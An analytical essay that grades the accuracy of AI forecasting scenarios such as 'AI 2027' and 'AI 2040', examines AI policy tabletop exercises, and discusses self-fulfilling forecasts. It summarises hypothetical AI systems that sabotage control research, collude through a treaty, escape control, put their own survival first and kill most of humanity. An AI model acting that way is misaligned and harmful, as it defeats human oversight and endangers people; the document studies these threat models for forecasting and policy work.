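The story was most wrong about propaganda. In it, AI makes censorship and persuasion so effective that by 2026 the internet has split into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, but that nobody outside the companies and the bot farms can measure the effect. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the factories were late and the shortage grew worse.

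*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years of the story.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The totals are sums of the yearly figures. The post's own totals for the last two columns are each one lower.)

More than half the predictions came true, but the share fell from 7 in 9 for 2022 to 7 in 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. The predictions averaged 1.43 on the 0-to-2 scale that Arb Research had used for the science fiction writers, compared with 0.82 for Asimov's. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, while Kokotajlo was predicting at most three years ahead in the part that was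 graded.

The grader also had the impression that claims about the technology were more accurate than claims about its effects on society. Collier's list of hits and misses fits this pattern, most clearly in the propaganda story.

There may also be a selection effect. People keep returning to this story partly because it did well. If other writers published detailed forecasts in 2021 that turned out wrong, few people would have graded them.

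### From coding agents to superintelligence

Kokotajlo started on a longer story in early 2024. His co-authors on *AI 2027* were Lifland, who led the all-time ranking of RAND's forecasting platform; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more readable. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote about one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the story and started again, and did this several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

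The plot follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which stands for whichever company is in the lead.

| Time in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order food or edit a spreadsheet but are unreliable. Coding agents sometimes save programmers days of work |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and concentrates on AI that helps with AI research |
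| Early 2026 | OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI's help |
| Mid-2026 | China, about six months behind and with 12% of the world's AI computing power, starts to merge its companies' research |
| Early 2027 | AI comes close to automating all coding. China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| Rest of 2027 | Each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence follows about a year after the automation of coding |

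In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan (2026) interviewed Lifland about what happens next in the scenario. As the AI systems grow more capable, they become misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. OpenBrain staff find signs that the systems are sabotaging research meant to keep them under control. The company carries on, and somebody leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*. With China only a few months behind, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

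The story then splits. In the "race" ending, the committee continues. The AI systems design successors that share their own goals, and companies and government offices come to depend on them. In 2028 robots start building more robots. The American and Chinese systems arrange a treaty that seems to end the arms race, but both systems are misaligned and the treaty serves only them. By 2030 people have no real power, and the systems kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

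In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI. The new method works, although nobody has had time to verify it. The two countries again reach a deal, but this time the American systems actually serve people.

Lifland said the team wrote two endings because they considered both plausible, worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were, and wanted to know what success would require. For a while they tried to write a good ending in which the world had much longer than a few months to solve the technical problem, but they could not find a politically realistic way for that to happen. This is one of the more useful results of the exercise, because many people assume that governments would stop AI development if the warning signs were bad enough.

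### How likely the authors thought it was

The authors did not simply choose the likeliest event at every point. Lifland explained that this would make a story too uneventful. Suppose that some dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. In every single month the likeliest outcome is that it doesn't happen, so a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome leaves it out. But the chance that it happens at least once in three years is:

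1 − 0.97³⁶ = 0.67

Lifland thought in retrospect that the story should perhaps have contained more such events, though each would have given critics something to attack.

AI 2027 depicts what its authors considered most likely on the main questions, such as whether AI becomes misaligned and whether governments get involved. Its details are often unlikely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the AI systems' particular goals in the story, because any specific guess about those goals would probably be wrong.

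The story in AI 2027 is only partly based on the research supplements published with it. The authors estimated computing power early and used those estimates directly in the story. They produced the timelines and takeoff forecasts late, when the story was mostly written, and Lifland said that these forecasts mainly explained reasoning the authors had already used. The flaws that critics found in the timelines model therefore weaken the published justification for the dates more than they change the story.

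### The year in the title

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when the group began writing. By publication it was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The group kept the earlier date partly because moving the story by a year would have meant rewriting much of it, and partly because they all still thought the most likely single year was 2027 or close to it. In a reply to *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's rival forecast, one member of the group gave about a 20% chance that AI would progress at least as fast as in the story.

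The press missed much of this. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists errors in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old modal year with dates from the new model. They also attributed to Kokotajlo a result the model had produced from Lifland's inputs.

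These mistakes made the change look much bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years (from 2028 to the end of 2030), and Lifland's by about three and a half (from 2031 to the start of 2035). Comparing 2027 with the new model's 2034 for superintelligence instead suggests a delay of seven years.

The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new modal years very prominently. It could also have conceded that readers naturally take a year in a title as the predicted date, and that a note added seven months later could not reach everyone who had already read the story.

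The medians have also moved a long way. Kokotajlo's was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, before it started moving later again. An honest forecaster's median may move this much in a fast-changing field, but the shifts are a reason not to base a plan on any one of those dates.

### The authors grade themselves

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first nine months of the scenario with actual events. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means that progress is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is half as fast as predicted.

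For example, the leading company was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and in the story its valuation reaches $500 billion in June. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October. The real increase therefore took about six months, compared with two to three in the story, so progress on this measure was a little under half as fast as AI 2027 predicted.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
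|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall pace was about 65%, so a year of real time covered about eight months of the story. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added that a preliminary analysis of new data had raised the figure to about 75%.

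The overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. A simple mean of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. In its grading, the AI Futures Project averaged within each category first, which reduces the weight of computing power and lowers the score to between 58% and 66%. The project gives a sensible reason in a footnote: it is much less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much of it companies will have.

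AI's time horizon on coding tasks advanced at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a typical run of the April 2025 forecasting model that reaches the story's milestones on time. Measured against the curve the group had shown on a public graph, the figure was 0.66, but that curve contained an error. People who had used the graph to check *AI 2027* would have concluded that progress was a third slower than predicted, when it was on schedule according to the model.

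The most disputed measure is how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the second half of the story. The speed-up grew at only 17% of the forecast pace. The blog Second Thoughts argued that this figure matters more than the 65%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that it was low mainly because they had overestimated the initial speed-up.

A hypothetical example illustrates their reply. Suppose that in April 2025 the authors thought AI made research 1.2 times as fast and expected this to rise to 1.5. They later learn that the true starting value was 1.0 and the present value is 1.25. Measured from the mistaken starting point, progress is (1.25 − 1.2) / (1.5 − 1.2), or 17% of what they predicted. But the actual increase was 0.25, or 83% of the predicted 0.3.

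A pace of 17% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the speed-up is growing at a sixth of the predicted rate. Second Thoughts still has a point, because a lower starting value delays everything that depends on it. Lifland himself called it a relevant change of mind.

The overall pace also gives rough new dates for the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence. In *AI 2027* the takeoff occupies 2027, which begins 21 months and ends 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At the revised pace of 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved their February estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

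The authors judged that most of the predictions without numbers also did well. Personal assistants appeared and struggled to find users, as in the story, while coding agents spread quickly. But they noted that some of the predictions were already true when published. A reader questioned the verdict that the leading company was zero to two months ahead, because the grading never identified the company and different companies lead in different skills.

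### Checks by other people

Outsiders have also checked parts of the story, though less systematically. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that reality was about one month behind at the end of September 2025, six months after the story was published. That is roughly 83% of the predicted pace, faster than the authors' own figure, but the post acknowledges that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify. *AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 predictions and reports that the risks in the story are arriving before the capabilities. Its author says he wants to create a sense of urgency, which is a reason to check his verdicts against the evidence he gives.

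FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who had worked on the timelines supplement but thought the story far-fetched. A year later they found an "unnerving number of parallels" between the story and real events. In the story, an AI system becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and OpenBrain later keeps a model from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws. It said this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, and it limited access to the model to about 40 organisations. FutureSearch moved its median date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031.

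Parallels between the story and real events are weaker evidence than a score, because a long story offers many chances to find them. FutureSearch admits that it cannot measure how many of the details were right. One of its examples fits rather badly. In the story, the government draws closer to the leading company, and people who worry about safety lose influence inside it. In reality, the American defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch also found little sign of the Chinese effort that drives the plot.

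All these checks cover the part of the story in which AI gradually improves. A commenter at Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is really two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an enormous leap, and that success with the first says little about the second. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose someone gives the leap a 20% chance and thinks the events of 2025 had a 60% chance if the leap is coming and a 50% chance if it is not. After seeing those events, the probability should be:

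0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.23

Almost any two views of AI's future implied similar predictions for 2025, so evidence from that year barely changes how likely each is to be right. Lifland replied that informative evidence will appear before the leap, though people will have to interpret it carefully.

The story's figures for the end of 2026 are a harder test. In the story, AI by then makes software research 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company has an annualised revenue of $55 billion. METR's November estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic is close to the first figure, but METR was measuring something broader. As of late November 2026, the AI Futures Project's blog listed no second full grading. In February the group had guessed that even complete data for 2026 would not settle whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

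### *AI 2040*, a plan in the form of a story

In July 2026 largely the same team published a normative scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. Announcing it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote that it described what they thought should happen, "*not* what *will* happen".

In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies have to publish all their AI research so that every country can check that the others are keeping to the limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they all advance slowly together. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modelled on the nuclear term "mutually assured destruction".

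AI 2027 took this form because of what its team calls "scenario scrutiny". The team argues that most proposals for AI policy fail when somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed. For example, someone might propose that an American company should pause if its AI shows signs of deception. A writer then has to decide who sees the signs, whether the chief executive believes them, what a rival three months behind does during the pause, and who declares the danger over. If every answer the writer can think of is implausible, the proposal has a problem that its one-sentence version hid.

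The authors suspect that few people do this because they gain little from it. It raises awkward questions about their own plans, and doing it to a rival's plan takes a lot of work for a small rhetorical gain.

Scenario scrutiny is good at finding missing steps but much worse at showing that a plan will work, since a determined writer can usually find one path to success. A plan that works in one story may fail in hundreds of others, which is why robust decision making tests each policy in many simulated futures. A writer can also fail to write the story because they lack imagination or don't know enough about how treaties come about.

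*AI 2040* recommends that governments adopt a plan and predicts what would happen if they did. Its story is therefore a conditional forecast, which people can check only if governments act on the plan, whereas they can check the predictions in *AI 2027* by waiting. If governments never adopt the plan, the story will not happen, but this will not show that the plan was bad.

Under the plan, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, even though the deal restricts AI and robots. That is about 70% a year for a decade, far beyond anything in economic history. A reader who rejects the figure may reasonably doubt other parts of the plan that depend on such growth.

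The obvious objection is that too many unlikely things have to go right. The two governments must reach a deal in time, inspectors must find secret projects, and the deal must last. Even if the deal had a 90% chance of surviving each year, its chance of surviving the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 would be only 0.9¹¹, or 31%. One reader of the announcement doubted the politics. The story seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will share the authors' view of AI as a race to superintelligence that they can manage only by working with China. It also omits the possibility that the government will take over the AI companies, which the reader thought politically tempting.

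A low chance of success is a weaker objection to a recommendation than to a prediction. A plan with a 5% chance of adoption may be worth pursuing if nothing better is available, and the authors ask critics to compare it with other actual plans. But the comparison has to include what happens if the plan is only half adopted. Suppose full adoption would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, while a half-kept deal, which is 20% likely, would raise it to 35% because only the more careful companies slow down. The expected gain is 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point and the expected loss is 0.20 × 5 = 1 point, so pursuing the plan would leave the risk unchanged on average. The authors have at least considered such failures, in supplements on covert projects and on the deal's decline.

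The dates are a more immediate problem. By November 2026 the group's own forecasters thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. If they are right, a deal in 2029 would come too late. The authors said in July that they wanted something like the plan soon because they didn't know how much time was left. But a version that could start in 2027 would need a different story, with less time for negotiation and probably fewer inspectors.

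### Is it only fiction?

Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of his work had felt like science fiction to her, and that many readers had asked why they should trust a story. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time sceptic of claims about AI progress, made the same criticism of *AI 2027*. In one sense the criticism is plainly correct, because OpenBrain does not exist and a professional writer made the text exciting. Experiments also suggest that a vivid sequence of events may seem more likely than it is.

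Kokotajlo defends stories as a complement to ordinary forecasts. Writing out every step sometimes shows that an idea is less plausible than it seemed, as when the authors could not write a long slowdown. It can also raise questions nobody had asked. While writing the 2021 story, Kokotajlo began to wonder what chatbots would say about their own feelings, and whether companies would train them to deny having any. Companies later faced that choice, and they have not all made the same one.

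He also argues that a story makes disagreements easier to find, since people who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff may mean different things by the words. The sceptic's rival forecast, for example, predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still be unable to tell original jokes, invent products people want or make important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident. One of the *AI 2027* authors agreed with most of that forecast as a description of the median case, but said AI could perhaps already tell original jokes. The two writers disagreed much less about the most likely course of events than their headlines suggest.

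Critics can answer that the AI 2027 story requires so many things to happen together that its probability is close to zero. The authors accept this for the details, and Lifland has a reasonable reply about many of them. He thinks that once misaligned systems run everything, the outcome for people is "overdetermined", so removing the biological weapon from the story would not save anyone. But his reply does not cover the steps that nearly every version of the story needs. AI has to automate research as well as coding, its developers have to fail to correct its goals, and people have to hand over control anyway. If each of those three steps had a 50% chance, given the earlier ones, the catastrophe would have a chance of about 13%, no matter how many ways the details could be filled in.

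The politics are harder to defend. In *AI 2027*, humanity's survival depends on a committee's vote, and the scenario has an ending for each result. The commenter at Second Thoughts complained that in the hopeful ending, people accept losing their jobs because they receive welfare. He expected mass unemployment to make closing the AI companies the main demand of voters in both parties. Writers can check their guesses about computing power against trend lines, but they have nothing comparable for how a society would react to losing most of its jobs within a few years. The tabletop exercises presumably helped, since other people made some of the choices, but the authors still decided which of those choices to include.

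Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 story should increase her confidence in *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. The newer story covers fewer years but more technological change, including AI that redesigns itself. He agreed that each added layer of speculation makes a story less likely. His record is good evidence that he understood where language models were heading. It is much weaker evidence about how governments and voters would respond to superintelligence, because his forecasts about society failed most clearly.

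## Role-play exercises and the observed effects of scenarios on decisions

In a role-play exercise, participants decide how the governments and companies in a scenario react, whereas a writer working alone has to make all of those decisions. Participants usually decide in a hurry and without knowing what the others are planning. Armies have long trained officers this way, and by the 1960s analysts were using such games to study nuclear war.

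### How a session runs

One of the longest-running exercises on AI is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in the late 2010s. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

The players form four teams, two representing the American and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and they may keep their own choices secret. The facilitator then determines the outcome.

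If the Chinese team secretly tries to steal Alphabet's research, the facilitator considers the two teams' scores for "cyber power", rolls dice and tells them the result, in private if necessary. Most games continue until somebody builds AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A final dice roll usually helps decide whether that AI is safe.

After each game the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form recounting the story and ranking 11 themes by prominence, but there are forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The published lessons come from three facilitators, all of whom had helped design the game. They listed what they had learned and sorted the answers into groups together. Nobody counted events in transcripts, so the lessons are the impressions of three experienced people.

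The AI Futures Project's exercise moves more slowly through a much shorter period. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a page from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, announces a version that starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built AI that can work as a remote employee. Players take the roles of the American government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AI systems themselves. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else.

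Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one session. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he writes that a dice roll determined his character's values, and that he had to put the AI's survival first whenever it conflicted with the good of humanity. He also notes that the exercise was limited because a real superintelligence would think of better plans than his.

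RAND's "Day After" exercises are more like committee meetings. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players advise the American president as members of the National Security Council.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | RAND's Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of players | 8 to 12 | About a dozen in Adler's session | 10 to 16 |
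| Simulated time | Two years a turn | One to three months a turn | Two meetings a week apart |
| What happens next | The facilitator decides, often with dice | The facilitator decides, often with dice | The organisers have written both turns in advance |

### What the exercises reveal

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players found that their best responses to different possible attackers were incompatible. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act first around Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped human control, they needed China's help to lock down computer networks quickly. They learned in the second turn that AI was responsible.

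The players found some measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but realised they did not know which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down.

A single game can be enough to expose a gap in preparedness. If experienced officials cannot say how the government would switch off a fleet of hijacked vehicles, somebody should find out, however unlikely the scenario is. Montgomery and Nelson credit Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise on a smallpox attack, with exposing conflicts between state and federal authorities and a lack of spare capacity in hospitals.

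The apparent gaps still need checking, because players may not know what the government can do. Only 17 of the 50 players in RAND's four runs were current or former government officials or staff, and the others were analysts. RAND has since used the method with more officials, and *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals exploited a government-backed AI model. RAND has run hundreds of simulations in total, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

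Exercises also reveal assumptions that players did not know they had. In Intelligence Rising, teams often spent simulated years building a lead in AI, then lost it because they neglected security and a rival stole their work. Players frequently objected when one company became rich enough to control the future by itself. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this objection may reflect either sensible judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and cite the East India Company as a precedent for such a powerful company.

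In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the dangers well and had spent the game talking about them.

### Why counting endings does not give a probability

It is tempting to turn that result into a forecast. If about 40 teams had faced the choice in 40 independent games, and none had waited, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the probability of waiting is below about 7%:

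1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.07

But the games were not independent. They had the same rules, the same three facilitators and similar players. Suppose the correlation between any two games was 0.3, which is an invented figure. The 40 games would then carry roughly as much information as:

40 / (1 + 39 × 0.3) = 3.1

With three independent games, the upper limit rises from 7% to about 63%. Even that figure would only describe how such players behave in this game. Their jobs, fortunes and countries are not at stake, and they have little reason to wait when the game is about to end.

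Some of the results also follow directly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments nearly always react too late, but they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, to persuade players that such speed was possible, and were dismayed when real progress came surprisingly close to the game's pace. The late reactions are still informative, because players could have avoided them and seldom did, but their frequency depends on the pace the designers chose.

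The safety roll has a similar effect. When several teams build the most advanced AI on the last turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one team and 0.7³, or 34%, with three. This assumes that the systems' failures are independent. If all the teams use the same safety technique, their systems will tend to be safe or unsafe together, and the chance with three teams could be close to 70%. A player who repeatedly saw three-way races end badly would therefore be learning partly about the game's use of separate rolls.

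Results also depend on who plays each role and what goals the role is given. Players presented China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, but most of the games took place in Europe or North America. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that players who portray a role confidently may not portray it accurately. In one session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, an American government determined to pause AI succeeded. In another, China was determined to pause AI but had far less computing power and influence to bargain with, and it failed. The share of sessions that end well therefore depends on how often the organisers choose each version.

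*AI 2027* drew on earlier exercises, and the session that Adler describes took its pace of progress from *AI 2027*. This makes the evidence somewhat circular, so such sessions cannot confirm the scenario's dates, even if many of them end in superintelligence.

Comparing versions of a game is more informative than counting how often each outcome occurs. If organisers randomly assigned groups to play with or without treaty inspections, and kept everything else the same, they could learn whether inspections affect how often *players* break a treaty. In Intelligence Rising, at least one party usually broke an agreement to slow down, but the games varied in too many ways to allow such a comparison.

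### Shell before the oil crisis

It is harder to establish whether people decide differently after an exercise. The Intelligence Rising facilitators saw large changes in players' beliefs and are studying these changes separately with surveys and interviews. But a game designed to make fast progress seem believable could change beliefs without making them more accurate.

Advocates of scenarios usually cite Shell for evidence about real decisions. In the standard account, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat, Shell used scenarios effectively and came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than other oil companies. This story did much to make scenario planning popular in business.

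Pierre Wack made a more limited claim in his 1985 article. He mainly wanted to change what managers took for granted, especially the belief that oil supplies would keep growing as they had before. He thought Shell's first set of scenarios gave managers little help with decisions because it mostly described uncertainties they already knew about. Wack had led the work, so he knew it well but was not a neutral judge of its value.

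Shell's scenarios could have improved its investments by changing its managers' assumptions. A manager who has thought through an embargo may stop building refineries sooner when one begins. To show that this happened, a historian would need records of projects that Shell cancelled, delayed or redesigned because of the scenarios, and evidence that rivals facing the same prices kept building. Without this evidence, Shell's oil fields, contracts and managers might explain its success just as well.

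In the early 1970s Shell also bought into an American nuclear reactor business, which turned out badly. Expecting oil to be scarce would have made nuclear power look more attractive, so if the scenarios did influence Shell's investments, they may have encouraged some of the bad ones too.

Luck is another possible explanation. Seven large companies dominated the international oil trade at the time. If all seven had planned equally well, each would have had a one-in-seven chance of doing best, and writers would probably have credited the winner's planning methods whatever they were. Because the number of companies that tried scenarios is unknown, one famous success is weak evidence of how often scenarios help. The before-and-after answers that Phadnis and colleagues collected from transport experts are better evidence.

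### When readers act on AI scenarios

In May 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, and worried that China would carry on if the United States stopped.

The committee in the story faces almost exactly that dilemma. But many American politicians were worried about Chinese AI before *AI 2027* came out, and Vance may have been one of them. His remarks show that he had encountered the scenario, but they don't show that it changed his mind or any policy.

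Semafor wrote in July 2026 that *AI 2027* had "made waves" in technology and politics, and described it as part of the AI safety movement's habit of motivating people through fear. Daniel Kokotajlo told the outlet that his group's aim in the later *AI 2040* was careful analysis, not persuasion. However, a forecast can influence people whatever its author intends, and a proposal for an international agreement is unlikely to succeed without persuading people.

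Financial markets can react to a published scenario within hours. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published an account of an economic crisis caused by AI in 2028, which it labelled a scenario and not a prediction. Shares in software and payments companies fell soon afterwards, and press reports linked the fall to the scenario.

A fall in share prices after a scenario spreads does not prove that the scenario caused it. An analyst would first have to subtract the part of the fall explained by the wider market. Suppose a company's shares dropped 6% on a day when the market dropped 1%, and that they usually move one and a half times as much as the market. The market would then explain 1.5 percentage points of the fall, leaving 4.5. Other news about the company or about AI might explain some or all of the rest. The evidence that the scenario had an effect would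 be stronger if shares in the companies it named fell more than shares in similar companies it did not name, and if they began to fall just as it spread.

Investors who did not believe the scenario could also have sold because they expected others to panic and wanted to sell first. A fall in prices would therefore be weak evidence that investors expected a crisis in 2028, and no evidence that one was coming.

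### Forecasts that change their own accuracy

When a forecast influences the outcome it predicts, it can help people coordinate. Moore's law began as an observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, about how quickly the number of components on a chip was growing. Sarma and colleagues recount how the semiconductor industry then built its technology roadmaps around this trend, and companies planned to keep up with it because they expected their competitors to. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

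The same process can be dangerous when the forecast is about a conflict. Montgomery and Nelson relay Nancy Kanwisher's argument that planning for surprise nuclear attacks led governments to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. A forecast that rivals will race to build superintelligence could have a similar effect if each government takes it as a reason to keep up. Optimistic forecasts of AI progress may also attract money and researchers that help bring that progress about.

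A simple model shows what this does to accuracy. Suppose that a race between two countries has a 30% chance if nobody forecasts one, and that every 10 percentage points in a published forecast add 5 to the real chance. If *f* is the forecast, the chance of a race is:

0.3 + 0.5*f*

If the risk is 30% plus half the published forecast, a forecaster who publishes 60% will be right, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. But her forecast will also have doubled the risk from 30%. Had she published 20%, the risk would have been 40%, so her forecast would have been too low, but the risk would have been lower than with the accurate forecast.

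A warning can make the disaster it forecasts less likely. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and every 10 percentage points in the forecast lead governments to take precautions that lower the chance by 5 points. If the forecast probability is *f*, the chance becomes 0.6 − 0.5*f*. A forecaster who says 60% lowers the chance to 30%, and if nothing happens, critics will say she exaggerated. To be accurate, she has to say 40%, because that forecast lowers the chance to 40%. To do the most good, she might have to say 100%, though governments would presumably stop listening to someone who did that often.

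This makes it hard to judge forecasters by their results. A forecaster who claims that her warning prevented a disaster should at least be able to name the precautions people took and explain how they worked.

The best remedy is to make the forecast conditional on policy, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance of disaster if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they adopt a particular set of safety rules. If they adopt the rules and no disaster follows, nobody can fairly cite that outcome as evidence that the 60% estimate was wrong.

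Nobody can give her credit for it either. Suppose a rival thinks the rules are useless and forecasts 10% with or without them. Once governments adopt the rules, both forecasters are scored on the same 10% and get the same Brier score. They disagreed only about what would happen without the rules, which can no longer be observed, so their scores can't show whether the rules were extremely valuable or a waste of money.

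Forecasters can get around this for some policies. If some American states adopt a rule on AI in hiring and others do not, researchers can compare them, though the states that adopt it may differ in other ways. A worldwide treaty on superintelligence would allow no such comparison, but researchers could still ask the two forecasters beforehand what inspectors would find in the treaty's first year. If she expects inspectors to uncover several dangerous projects and they find none, her 60% becomes harder to defend, unless the treaty had already led everyone to shut those projects down.
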